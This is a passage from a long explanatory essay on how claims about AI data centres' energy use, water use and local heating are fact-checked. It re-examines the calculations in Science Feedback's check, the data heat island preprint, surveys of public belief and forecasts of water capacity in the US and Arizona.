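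Google's record fits that pattern. While energy per Gemini prompt was falling 33-fold, the company's overall emissions rose 11% in 2024, although Axios notes that, by Google's accounting, emissions from its data centers' energy fell 12%. Gujral and colleagues accept that the efficiency gains can be real, but they set a demanding standard, under which a company can't call its expansion sustainable until its total burdens fall. Even someone who rejects that standard can agree that a per-prompt figure doesn't measure the total.

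### What companies disclosed in 2026

Most companies still reported only direct water use. Meta remained the exception, reporting 19 billion gallons of indirect consumption for 2024, according to *AI infrastructure consumes far more water than tech companies report* (Kitson, 2026). Google and Microsoft did not tell Latitude Media whether they tracked their indirect use.

In June 2026 Microsoft reported that its average WUE had fallen from 2.3 liters per kWh in the early 2000s to 0.27 in 2025, and that its new AI data centers use no water for cooling once they are running. Silicon Canals points out that these figures leave out the water used to generate electricity, make chips and build the data centers.

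Kitson reports that Google's total water consumption rose 34% in 2025. The company has not said how much of its water use comes from Gemini, search or YouTube. Its earlier figures imply that it consumed about 7 billion gallons of fresh water in 2024. The figure of 0.26 mL, or about five drops, per Gemini text prompt may be accurate, but a billion such prompts a day would use only about 25 million gallons a year, less than 0.4% of the 2024 total.

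California's legislature passed two bills on data center water use in the summer of 2026. One would require operators to report their water sources and use when they apply for business permits, which could supply some of the data needed to check Altman's claims. The other would stop local governments from approving a new data center unless the developer discloses its water plans. Technology companies and business groups opposed both bills. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier version in 2025, citing the possible effect of "rigid reporting requirements" on businesses. Both bills were waiting for his signature when CalMatters published its fact-check in September.

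## Who checks the figures, and how

CalMatters could not determine whether Altman's almond claim was true because the data belonged to OpenAI. Everyone who checks figures about AI has this problem, but they can still find out where a number came from, whether its parts are consistent with each other and whether it is physically plausible.

### Ten conversations a day and a flight to Paris

Fact-checking organizations trace a claim to its source, ask specialists about it and publish a verdict. Science Feedback's *Training and using ChatGPT uses a lot of energy* examined a claim in a French LinkedIn post from February 15, 2025, that using GPT-4 ten times a day for a year emits as much carbon dioxide as one flight from New York to Paris.

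The post had taken the comparison from an article that the French news outlet Vert published in November 2024. Vert had used EcoLogits, the calculator that Ren later named as the source of the 140 Wh figure for an email. Science Feedback, a nonprofit that asks scientists to review claims, entered Vert's assumptions and got the same result:

- a "small conversation" with GPT-4 emits about 272 grams
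- 272 grams × 10 × 365 = about 992 kg a year

It then ran the flight through five online calculators, which gave 322 to 1,000 kg per passenger. The claim is almost exactly right at the top of that range. The lowest figure would make a year of conversations equal to three flights. It came from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), whose method was the most transparent. But ICAO counts only the fuel burned in flight, while EcoLogits also counts making and disposing of the hardware. The result also depends on the task Vert chose. Writing ten tweets a day instead of having ten conversations lowers the EcoLogits total to 124 kg.

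Anne-Laure Ligozat, a French computer science professor who studies the environmental impact of digital technology, told Science Feedback that the tool's method was sound and that the claim "probably gives a correct order of magnitude", though with high uncertainty. Ligozat was more doubtful about multiplying the estimate for one query by 3,650. A small server can handle a few queries a day, but thousands a day need a different machine, which takes more resources to make and may process each query more efficiently.

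Science Feedback concluded that the claim could mislead people who saw it without its caveats, and that nobody could calculate exact numbers without data from OpenAI. It did not give the claim a rating such as "true" or "false".

Science Feedback's fact-check missed the biggest problem, the energy estimate. It repeated without question that generating a tweet takes 55 Wh, enough to run a 60-watt bulb for almost an hour. If a tweet is about 50 tokens, it would have cost 0.3 cents at GPT-4's launch price, but 55 Wh of electricity costs 0.33 cents at 6 cents per kWh. The electricity alone would therefore have cost more than the user paid, and the same is true of the 140 Wh email. The two figures are also roughly consistent, since 55 Wh for 50 tokens works out at 132 Wh for an email of 120 tokens. That supports Ren's statement that the email figure came from EcoLogits.

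The conversation has eight times the emissions of a tweet, so it would be about 400 tokens long and use 440 Wh. The highest price-based estimate for GPT-4 is 6 Wh for an email, which implies about 20 Wh for the conversation. At 20 Wh each, ten conversations a day would emit about 25 kg a year at the average rate for US data centers, less than a tenth of even ICAO's figure for the flight. Science Feedback reproduced Vert's result, which showed that Vert had used the calculator correctly but did not show that the calculator was accurate.

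### Reporters, readers and other checkers

Reporters can check an earlier claim by supplying context that the headline left out. Transformer's *We’re getting the argument about AI's environmental impact all wrong* re-examined a headline claim that "Texas AI centers guzzle 463m gallons" while residents had to cut back on showers. The total covered 2023 and 2024, so it came to a little over 600,000 gallons a day, compared with the 2.3 billion that Texas homes use daily.

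The new comparison is also flawed, because the Austin Chronicle story behind the headline was about central Texas, while the 2.3 billion gallons is for homes in the whole state. Transformer also cites an estimate that data centers could use 130 million gallons a day in 2025. That is about 200 times the earlier rate, far more than a year or two of growth could explain, so the two figures almost certainly cover different groups of data centers. The larger figure would be nearly 6% of household use, compared with 0.03% for the smaller one. The Transformer article also says the 88-fold error in the 2019 training estimates was in the figure for BERT, but it was in the figure for the architecture search.

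Readers sometimes report errors through comments or letters. One reader commented on a Masley post about satellite images that he had written the area of a square 0.5 km on each side as 0.5 square kilometers, when it is 0.25. The post now states the area correctly. Comments depend on the author reading and answering them, and an editor can decline to print a letter.

Social media users can add notes to posts, so corrections reach people who would never look for a rebuttal. On X, a note appears only after contributors who usually disagree with each other have rated it helpful, and many people may have seen the post by then. A note is long enough to explain that a total covers two years, but too short to work through an energy estimate.

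Some researchers present evidence to legislators, who can force companies to publish data. Ren's slides for Vermont legislators, for example, covered the demand that cooling puts on public water systems. Such evidence can shape a law, but it doesn't correct the articles that carried a misleading figure.

Independent writers can publish as soon as they spot a problem, and can criticize a newspaper's whole approach as well as single numbers. O'Malley (2026), in *The Guardian’s data centre reporting is needlessly hysterical*, complained that some of the Guardian's claims were "not exactly wrong" but lacked significant context. O'Malley openly takes a side, and the same post promotes a podcast episode in which he argues that Britain needs to build data centers.

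### Checks that need no inside information

A reporter with a calculator could have caught many of the errors in these cases. Six checks cover most of them:

1. **Find the first source.** The trail from LinkedIn to Vert to EcoLogits ends at a calculator with a notice that its estimates are less precise for closed models such as GPT-4.
2. **Convert the units.** CP24's *Scientists have found an alarming environmental impact of vast data centres* (2026), a copy of a CNN story, reported that temperatures near data centers "reached up to 16.4 degrees Fahrenheit". That is about –9°C. The researchers had found a *rise* of 9.1°C, which is a rise of 16.4°F. A copy published the next day had the correct wording.
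3. **Divide by people and days.** The figure that Hao used for Cerrillos would have left each resident less than a glass of water a day.
4. **Compare with the machine's power draw.** A conversation that uses 440 Wh would occupy a whole 10 kW server for more than two and a half minutes. If 64 users shared the server, the conversation would have to last 2.8 hours.
5. **Ask what the number counts.** Both sides of a comparison need the same scope. Koomey told WIRED that he is increasingly convinced that water used at power plants should not be part of a data center's footprint, because people don't usually count it for other industries. Those who do count it should also add it to the figure for the golf course or household on the other side.
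6. **Ask the author whether the number is current.** Ren had already revised the bottle-per-email estimate when BGR repeated it in June 2026.

The six checks work best on errors of a factor of ten or more, so a figure can pass all of them and still be wrong by a factor of two or three.

### The "data heat island"

A claim about heat spread widely in spring 2026 and drew answers from several kinds of checker. Marinoni, Cambria and colleagues (2026), in *The data heat island effect*, a preprint, reported that the land surface warms by 2°C on average after an AI data center starts operating. They used satellite measurements from 2004 to 2024 and the locations of 8,472 data centers outside dense urban areas. After removing seasonal effects, they calculated for each site:

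rise = surface temperature in the opening month − average of the previous 60 months

The average rise was 2.07°C, with a range from 0.3 to 9.1°C. The researchers found some warming up to 10 km away and counted 343 million people living within that distance.

CNN's report, reprinted in The Financial Gazette as *Scientists have found an alarming environmental impact of vast data centers* (2026), opened by saying that data centers were "making life hotter for more than 340 million people". Further down, it explained that the study measured surface temperature and had not been peer reviewed. It also quoted Ralph Hintemann of the Borderstep Institute, a German sustainability research group, who said the effects "seem very high".

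Satellites measure the surface temperature of roofs, roads and fields, which can be very different from the temperature of the air above them. Reports on city heat often confuse the two. The University of Illinois's *New AI-assisted climate study reveals what urban heat really feels like* notes that claims of neighborhoods 20°F hotter than others often rely on satellite data instead of the conditions people experience. Marinoni and colleagues had not measured air temperature, so they had no evidence that anyone was experiencing more heat.

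They also assumed that heat from the servers might explain the rise, and did not compare data centers with other new buildings. Masley made this his main objection within days. He argued that roofs and car parks are hotter than the grass they replace, so a satellite would see similar warming at a new Walmart. He then calculated whether waste heat could explain a rise of 1.5°C within 1.6 km:

- a large data center's 100 megawatts, spread over 8 million square meters = 12.5 watts per square meter
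- the ground loses at least 10 watts per square meter for each degree it warms, so a rise of 1.5°C needs at least 15

On these numbers, if all the waste heat went into the ground, it could account for up to 1.25°C of the warming, which is most but not all of the rise. Masley guessed that only 2% to 5% of the heat gets there. From that guess, he concluded that waste heat explains 1% to 3% of the warming. He gave no source for the guess, and elsewhere in the post he put the limit at 1%.

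A better figure for the size of the data centers makes the guess unnecessary. In *Data centers face new scrutiny over heat island effect*, an analysis for the industry group Uptime Institute, Judge (2026) points out that most of the preprint's "AI hyperscalers" were smaller facilities of 10 to 20 megawatts that predate the AI boom. By Masley's formula, facilities of that size could warm the ground by at most 0.13 to 0.25°C, even if none of their heat escaped.

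Two teams have since taken more direct measurements. Between June and October 2025, David Sailor and colleagues at Arizona State University drove cars with temperature sensors around four data centers near Phoenix and compared the air upwind and downwind. ASU News' *Turning down the heat from data centers* (2026) reports the results. In November 2026 a journal published a study of 12 data centers near Tokyo. *New Study Challenges Data Heat Island Claims Around Hyperscale Data Centres* (Harper, 2026) summarizes that study for the publisher.

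| Account | What the researchers measured | Change | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marinoni and colleagues | Ground surface | 2.07°C warmer on average | At the site, with weaker warming up to 10 km away |
| ASU News | Air downwind | 0.7 to 0.9°C warmer on average, 2.2°C at most | Up to about 0.5 km away |
| Harper, daytime | Ground surface | 1.8 to 2.2°C cooler | Near the data center |
| Harper, night | Ground surface | Less than 0.3°C warmer | Several kilometers around clusters |

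The Tokyo team calculated that warming as large as that reported in the preprint would take 6 to 43 times more heat than the data centers can release. In dry and continental climates, they found that the ground warmed at night during construction, before the servers were running, as it does around new warehouses. This supports Masley's view that construction matters more to the warming than computing does.

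Judge also wrote that hot roofs and car parks were enough to explain the preprint's result. The daytime cooling is harder to reconcile with that explanation. Near Tokyo, modern roofs reflected more sunlight than the cropland or open fields they replaced. The preprint itself now looks odder too, because the smallest change it reports at any site is a rise of 0.3°C. Across thousands of sites, ordinary variation in the weather should have made at least some cooler than their five-year average.

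The Phoenix measurements give the concern about heat some basis. Sailor argues that even an extra degree or two Fahrenheit matters in a city that is already dangerously hot, partly because people then use more air conditioning, which releases more heat. Judge expects waste heat to increase as data centers grow. But the effect Sailor's team measured reached about five city blocks, not 10 km.

News coverage overstated the evidence in both directions. In August, when the heat claim had become part of a dispute over the data centers in Slough, west of London, CBS News' *Is a massive data center hub heating up a town outside London?* (2026) carried a summary saying that residents were "likely very literally feeling the heat". The Phoenix results make that plausible for people living next to a large data center, but not for a whole town. After the Tokyo study came out, Bolt (2026) wrote in *Another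 False Claim About AI Data Centers Just Fell Apart*, on the conservative site Townhall, that the research debunked heat islands and that data centers "may cool surroundings". The cooling was in daytime ground temperatures around 12 sites in one region. Harper's summary also mentions that exhaust vents can warm the air by up to 1°C within a few hundred meters in dry climates.

The Tokyo study needs some scrutiny too. Its lead author, Jiawei Jing, works for the Makuhari Development Corporation, and Harper does not say whether the company has an interest in data centers.

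### Masley and the objections to his work

Masley appears in so many of these disputes that his own reliability matters. The introduction to *Data Centers Are Fine, Actually*, a Carnegie Endowment podcast (Bateman and Masley, 2026), calls him "the most influential debunker of data center myths". Matt Yglesias and Noah Smith, two writers with large followings, have linked to his main post, "The AI Water Issue Is Fake". He told WIRED that he was not an expert but "just some guy" who had grown curious after people at parties criticized him for using ChatGPT.

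The best argument for his work is that he shows his calculations, so others can check them without trusting him. Hao confirmed the unit error he found in her book, and Ren revised the estimate for an email after corresponding with him.

Some readers are suspicious of Masley's background. The podcast Chain of Thought introduced him as director of Effective Altruism DC. The effective altruism movement tries to work out how to do the most good and has put a lot of effort into the dangers of advanced AI, so his role doesn't give him an obvious reason to defend the industry. Masley writes that he is "very worried about risks from advanced AI", and that people ask why he doesn't go along with the misconceptions for the sake of AI safety. He doubts that the backlash against data centers would do much for safety on its own.

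According to WIRED, the AI Infrastructure Coalition, an industry group, approvingly shared one of Masley's posts about energy prices. Masley keeps a long disclaimer on his site rejecting accusations that the industry pays him. The coalition's approval doesn't make his arithmetic wrong, but it is a reason to check his posts carefully.

A more serious objection concerns his comparisons with national totals. One of his main arguments is that other industries use far more water than AI. The coalition's leaders similarly wrote that data centers use less water than America's golf courses. Published figures support that comparison. WIRED reports that 16,000 US courses each use 100,000 to 2 million gallons a day, for a total of at least 1.6 billion. The Berkeley laboratory's estimate for US data centers in 2023 works out at about 48 million gallons a day on site, and well under a billion including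 the power plants that supply them.

Google's Iowa data center, the company's largest water consumer, used about 2.7 million gallons a day in 2024, more than the top of the range for a golf course. A low national total doesn't show whether a town with a small water system can meet that kind of demand. *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (Akinade, Amanambu and colleagues, 2026), a review that Ren co-wrote, found that demand at ten US sites ranged from 0.2% to 134% of the local community's capacity. Fengqi You, an engineering professor at Cornell, told WIRED that data center water use was not a nationwide crisis but would be "a big problem" in places already short of water. Koomey agreed that each project needs its own assessment. Masley does sometimes make local comparisons, as he did for Cerrillos, but a title like "The AI Water Issue Is Fake" ignores the sites at the top of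 that range.

He also makes mistakes. He used the wrong conversion for a million gallons a day in his post about Hao's book, and gave two different limits for the effect of waste heat in his heat island post. He wrote that the warming in what appears to be the Phoenix study falls to "basically zero just a little farther away", although Sailor's team could still detect it a third of a mile from the fence. In the same post, he speculated that the preprint's researchers wanted media attention, and wrote that the media group More Perfect Union does "nothing but lie on this topic". He had no evidence about the researchers' motives, and accusations like these make people less likely to accept a correction.

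After reading the preprint himself, Masley also uploaded it to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, which raised most of the main objections in about a minute, including the lack of a comparison with other buildings. He argued that CNN could have done the same. But Claude's answer assumed a "large dark-roofed building" hotter than the field it replaced, an assumption that the Tokyo measurements later contradicted. A chatbot can quickly list questions for a reporter to ask, but someone still has to look for evidence.

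Masley had suggested that the temperature jumped when a data center opened because builders add the roof and car park last. Before the Tokyo study corrected him, people who knew more about architecture told him that roofs are often cooler than the construction site. He crossed out the explanation, left it visible, and wrote that the graph was now "a deep mystery to me".

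## What corrections change, and what they leave out

Only people who open Masley's post can see that he crossed out his explanation. Surveys and experiments give some idea of what other people believe about AI's footprint and how they respond to figures about it.

### A survey of 77 people

Patkar, Rani and colleagues (2026), in *From Perception to Action*, reported that 88.3% of the people they surveyed misjudged how much energy a chatbot uses, although 94.8% claimed at least some awareness of the subject. The researchers surveyed 77 people in March and April 2025, recruiting them through mailing lists, LinkedIn and direct emails. About two-thirds worked in research, education or software. The sample was not random, and even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

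One question asked how a ChatGPT query compares with a Google search:

| Answer | People |
|---|---|
| Less energy | 2 |
| The same | 2 |
| Twice as much | 6 |
| Five times | 37 |
| Ten times | 25 |
| Don't know | 5 |

The 88.3% is 68 people, which is also the number who answered two, five or ten times. But Patkar and colleagues put a query at 0.3 to 0.4 Wh and a search at about 0.04 Wh, a ratio of 7.5 to 10. If they got the total by adding the people who answered two, five and ten, they counted the 25 who chose ten, the best answer, as wrong and left out the four who were furthest off. Counting everyone who gave an answer other than ten would bring the share to 61%. The ratio is also doubtful, because Google has not published an energy figure for a search since 2009.

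The other question asked how many ChatGPT prompts use as much energy as fully charging an iPhone 14. Patkar and colleagues give the right answer as 30 to 40, which was not among the options. Seventeen people chose 20, which overestimates the energy used per prompt, and the other 60 chose answers from 50 to 10,000, which underestimate it. Whether an answer is an overestimate or an underestimate depends partly on how much energy a phone charge is assumed to use. With the US Environmental Protection Agency's newer estimate of 22 Wh per charge, the right answer would be 55 to 73 prompts. The 19 people who chose 50 would then have slightly overestimated the energy per prompt, bringing the totals to 36 overestimates and 41 underestimates.

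The survey therefore doesn't show that the public has come to believe the exaggerated figures. A third of this technically minded group chose "ten times", the ratio news stories had been repeating for two years, but nobody asked them where they had learned it.

### How well corrections work

Psychologists have studied corrections for decades, often with invented news stories. In a 1994 experiment, Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert had people read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. An early message mentioned paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one said the closet had been empty. Many readers remembered the correction but still drew on the paint and gas when they answered questions about the fire. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. It was weaker when the correction gave another cause for the fire, such as arson.

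Corrections still substantially reduce belief in false claims. In 2021 Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood published experiments on 22 fact-checks in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom. Some participants saw a false claim, some saw the claim followed by a fact-check, and others saw neither. The fact-checks lowered belief in the false claims by about 0.59 points on a five-point scale, while seeing a false claim without a fact-check raised belief by less than 0.07. Most of the improvements were still measurable more than two weeks later.

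If these results carry over to AI's footprint, replacing 3 Wh with 0.3 Wh should work better than only saying that 3 Wh is wrong. Corrections will probably have less effect in practice, for two reasons. Porter and Wood showed their participants the fact-check, whereas most people who saw the bottle-per-email graphic probably never saw a rebuttal, and outlets kept repeating the claim after Ren had revised it. Many of the figures are also misleadingly framed rather than false, so a correction has to explain what the number measured, which is harder to remember than "true" or "false".

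Research on chatbot users has looked more at how people respond to energy figures than at how they respond to corrections. In *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, Klesel and Messer (2026) gave 365 people a choice between a large language model and a smaller, more efficient one. Showing the energy use of each raised the odds of choosing the smaller model more than 12-fold. If 30% would have chosen it anyway, a 12-fold increase in the odds would raise that share to about 84%, which is less than three times as many people. Those who chose the smaller model were less satisfied with it and rated its quality lower, which Klesel and Messer attribute to a placebo effect.

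The experiment tested disclosure, not correction, but it makes accuracy seem more important. People choosing between two models can't check the energy figures on the screen, so a wrong figure could presumably influence their choice as much as a correct one.

### Figures built into software

Software that uses a figure keeps producing new numbers from it until somebody changes the code, whereas a figure in a news story ages with the story. *GPTFOOTPRINT* (Graves, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes a browser extension that adds a panel to the ChatGPT website showing the energy and water a person has used. It converts the energy into hours of running a light bulb, then miles in a Tesla, and the water into cups, bathtubs and hot tubs. After every seven queries or so, a window suggests taking a break.

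The extension counts 2.9 Wh of energy and 16.9 mL of water for every query. The energy figure is an estimate that de Vries had called an upper limit for early 2023, and the water figure is Li and colleagues' US average for GPT-3. The two are inconsistent because the water figure assumes 4 Wh per answer. At 2.9 Wh, the same formula gives 12.3 mL. Based on the current estimate of 0.3 Wh for an ordinary question, the extension overstates energy about tenfold and water about 13-fold. Its figures can also be too low. For privacy reasons, it doesn't read queries, so it counts a request to summarize a book the same as a request for a synonym.

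Nine students used the extension for a week. They said they had learned a lot from it (4.11 out of 5 on average), and several felt guilty or shocked. One wrote that the total was more water than they regularly drank. At 16.9 mL a query, reaching the two liters an adult needs in a day would take about 118 queries, and users in an earlier trial averaged six a day. The extension's panel kept a running total, so the student may have been comparing several days of queries with one day of drinking.

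The students' total number of ChatGPT queries rose 18.6%, with four students asking fewer questions than before and four asking more. One student's queries rose 1,500% because of "necessary writing", so the total is a poor measure of the extension's effect.

Graves and colleagues can't be blamed for missing the lower estimates, because their trial probably took place around January 2025, just before Epoch AI published its recalculation. One participant mentioned the Los Angeles wildfires as a recent event. Patkar and colleagues later built a similar tool using estimates for GPT-4o. In their trial, 11 people sent 278 prompts, which would have used 309 Wh if all had gone to GPT-4o. GPTFootprint would have shown 806 Wh for the same prompts.

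Research papers preserve old figures in much the same way. All three of these papers are about informing users, and each one repeats a misleading number in its introduction:

- Graves and colleagues write that a query uses ten times more energy than a web search.
- Patkar and colleagues write that training "a single large NLP model" can emit as much carbon as several cars do in their lifetimes.
- Klesel and Messer write that one medium-length GPT-3 response takes half a liter of water, which is 10 to 50 times what Li and colleagues estimated.

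A correction in a newspaper would not change any of them, and later researchers may cite these papers instead of the original estimates.

### Old emails and official advice

In August 2025, during a drought in England, the National Drought Group published a list of ways to save water at home. The group, which includes government agencies and water companies, advised people to delete old emails and pictures because data centers need vast amounts of water for cooling.

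Critics objected that stored files need hardly any cooling. A rough calculation supports them. Suppose someone deletes 10 gigabytes that a company keeps in three copies, on 20-terabyte hard drives drawing 10 watts each:

- 30 gigabytes ÷ 20,000 gigabytes × 10 watts = 0.015 watts
- 0.015 watts × 8,760 hours = 0.13 kWh a year
- 0.13 kWh × 0.36 liters per kWh, the US average for on-site water = 0.047 liters

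Deleting the files would save 47 mL of water a year, or about half a second of a running tap. Even that would happen only if the company ran fewer drives as a result, and it would help with the drought only if the files were stored in England. The advice treated data centers' water use as if it were spread evenly over the data they store, but nearly all of the water goes to cooling machines that are computing.

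Policy papers can also repeat forecasts without their conditions. The executive summary of the Water Foundation's *Water & Data Centers* (2026) says that US data centers' direct water consumption should rise from 17–19 billion gallons a year to 60–110 billion by 2030. "Small Bottle, Big Pipe", the study of public water systems that Ren co-wrote, gives the same range, but only if data centers keep using as much water per kWh as they did in 2024. Wierman and Ren add that large efficiency gains could halve those figures. The summary leaves out both the condition and the lower scenario, in a paper that supports temporary bans on new data centers.

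### The hottest day of the year

The main objection to debunking is that a small figure per query is little help in judging whether a town has enough water. If a data center uses a million gallons on a hot day and answers 14.6 billion prompts, each prompt takes only 0.26 mL, or five drops, as in Google's estimate for Gemini, but the water company still has to supply the million gallons.

Wierman and Ren studied this problem for direct water use. A water system has to be large enough for its busiest day, and data centers that cool by evaporation use most of their water in hot weather, when everyone else is also using more. On its peak day, such a data center often needs six times its daily average, and sometimes more than ten times. Annual totals don't show this peak, and neither does WUE, which companies report as a yearly average.

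A data center with 100 megawatts of computing equipment, modest by current standards, generally needs 0.5 to 2.5 million gallons of water on its peak day if it relies on evaporative cooling. In the latest national survey of spare treatment capacity, from 2006, water systems serving 10,001 to 50,000 people had an average of 0.84 million gallons a day to spare. Wierman and Ren think the situation is similar or worse today.

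Data centers sometimes request more water than the local system can spare. When a developer asked for 6 million gallons a day in Newton County, Georgia, a representative of the water authority said "we just don't have the water". A request for 1.2 million gallons a day in a Wisconsin town led to upgrades that cost the developer over $100 million. A data center in Indiana recirculates the water that cools its servers, but it has still reserved 8 million gallons a day to cool the building by evaporation in the hottest weather. It may not be able to run at full capacity until that supply is ready in 2031.

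They project that data centers nationwide will need 697 to 1,451 million gallons a day of new water capacity by 2030 if water use per kWh stays at its 2024 level. They compare this with New York City's average supply of about 1,000 million gallons a day. In the University of California's announcement of the study, Danelski called the new capacity "roughly equal to the typical daily water supply of New York City".

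Danelski made clear that the figure was for peak capacity, but someone who remembers only the comparison will probably think that data centers are about to use as much water as New York. Converting the study's annual totals to daily averages shows how different that would be:

| US data centers, direct use | Million gallons a day | Share of New York's average supply |
|---|---|---|
| New peak capacity needed by 2030, at 2024 water use per kWh | 697 to 1,451 | 70% to 145% |
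| New peak capacity, if water use per kWh falls 10% a year | 227 to 604 | 23% to 60% |
| Average withdrawal in 2030, at 2024 water use per kWh | 219 to 411 | 22% to 41% |
| Average consumption in 2030, at 2024 water use per kWh | 164 to 301 | 16% to 30% |

The comparison is also between the data centers' busiest days and an average day in New York. The capacity would be spread over many separate water systems, which can't share it the way power companies share electricity. A national total helps estimate the cost of the pipes and treatment plants, but it can't show which towns will run short.

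The announcement gave the cost as $10 billion to $58 billion, but the study's range starts at $7 billion if water use per kWh stays the same and at $2 billion if it falls quickly.

One weakness of the projection is that data center operators rarely disclose their peak water use, so Wierman and Ren had to estimate it from government records, utility data and planning documents. Some of these sources give the amount a company reserved, which can be far more than it uses, as with Google's 169 liters a second in Chile. The difference matters less here than it did for Hao's book, because a utility has to keep reserved capacity available whether or not the company uses it. A bigger uncertainty is how many operators will switch to dry cooling, which uses no water on site.

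Dry cooling can use more electricity. Wierman and Ren cite company figures showing that cooling with water can cut a data center's electricity use by 25% to 35%. They therefore want operators to switch between wet and dry cooling depending on whether water or electricity is scarcer that day, rather than avoid water everywhere. They also want operators to report their peak use and pay for the capacity they need.

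Local comparisons need as much care as national ones. Nield (2026) wrote in *One-Quarter of Data Centers Are Located in Water-Stressed Areas, Study Shows* that larger data centers can consume as much water a day as a town of 50,000 people. Western Water's *DATA CENTERS AND WATER* (2026), a summary of a report for Congress, compares a large data center's water use with that of about 2,600 households, or some 6,500 people. Both comparisons can be true because "large" has no fixed meaning and cooling systems differ, but a town can't use either to estimate how much water a particular project would need.

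The local figure often isn't public. The headline of Becker (2026), *Data centers are guzzling California's water. We have no idea how much*, says both that the amount is large and that nobody knows it. The article itself is about the lack of disclosure.

### Arizona and the Colorado River

In Arizona, it is also easy to make the opposite mistake and blame data centers for a water shortage they did not cause. The seven states that share the Colorado River failed to agree on how to reduce their use, so the federal government made its own plan. According to WNYC's *Arizona's taps won't run dry, but water bills will go up*, the plan cuts Arizona's supply from the river by 27% each year through 2028. Arizona also has more than 150 data centers, and many residents suspected a connection.

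In *'No Extra Water'* (2026), researchers told Tucson Weekly that data centers were not responsible for the shortage so far, though it was hard to establish how much water each one used. The available totals support them. Earlier in 2026, Grist reported Ceres's estimate that Phoenix's data centers directly used about 385 million gallons a year and could eventually use ten times as much. Even the higher figure would be less than 0.5% of the region's water use in 2024, while agriculture accounts for about 35%.

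Farming also dominates water use across the river basin. The Gulf Today opinion article *Arizona's water is vanishing before AI gets a crack at it* (2025) cites a study that found alfalfa and grass hay used 6.24 million acre-feet of river water a year between 2000 and 2019, nearly a third of all use. The 385 million gallons come to about 1,200 acre-feet, or 0.02% of the water used for hay.

*Arizona data centers drive up water demand* (Hager, 2026) reports that most of the water use of Arizona's data centers is indirect, as it is elsewhere. Ceres projects that the state's power plants could eventually use 14.5 billion gallons a year to supply data centers, four times as much as now. Sarah Porter, a water policy researcher at Arizona State University, told Phoenix New Times that Ceres had not accounted for power generation using less water as utilities add renewable energy.

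Even with the full 14.5 billion gallons included, data centers would account for less than 2.4% of the Phoenix region's water use. But many power plants are in rural areas that may depend on groundwater, and a regional percentage is as uninformative about those areas as a national one.

The Brockovich Report, a newsletter, instead criticizes the federal plan for rationing a shrinking river without mentioning data centers. This is compatible with what the researchers said, because data centers can add to demand while the supply is falling even if they did not cause the current cuts.

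The annual share also doesn't show how much water is used on the hottest days. Microsoft told Grist that its water-cooled data centers in Arizona consume water only when the temperature is above 85°F, so they use it in the season when Phoenix needs the most water. The company says any new data centers it builds there will need no water for cooling.

Several Arizona cities already plan for large water users. Phoenix, Mesa and Avondale limit how much water an industrial site can use and require developers who want more to buy additional supplies. In Buckeye, west of Phoenix, the mayor says that a planned data center complex will use less water than the roughly 2,000 homes once planned for the land. Porter, who told Grist that there was no "hair-on-fire context right now", is more concerned that once cities commit water to a data center, they can't offer it to another business.
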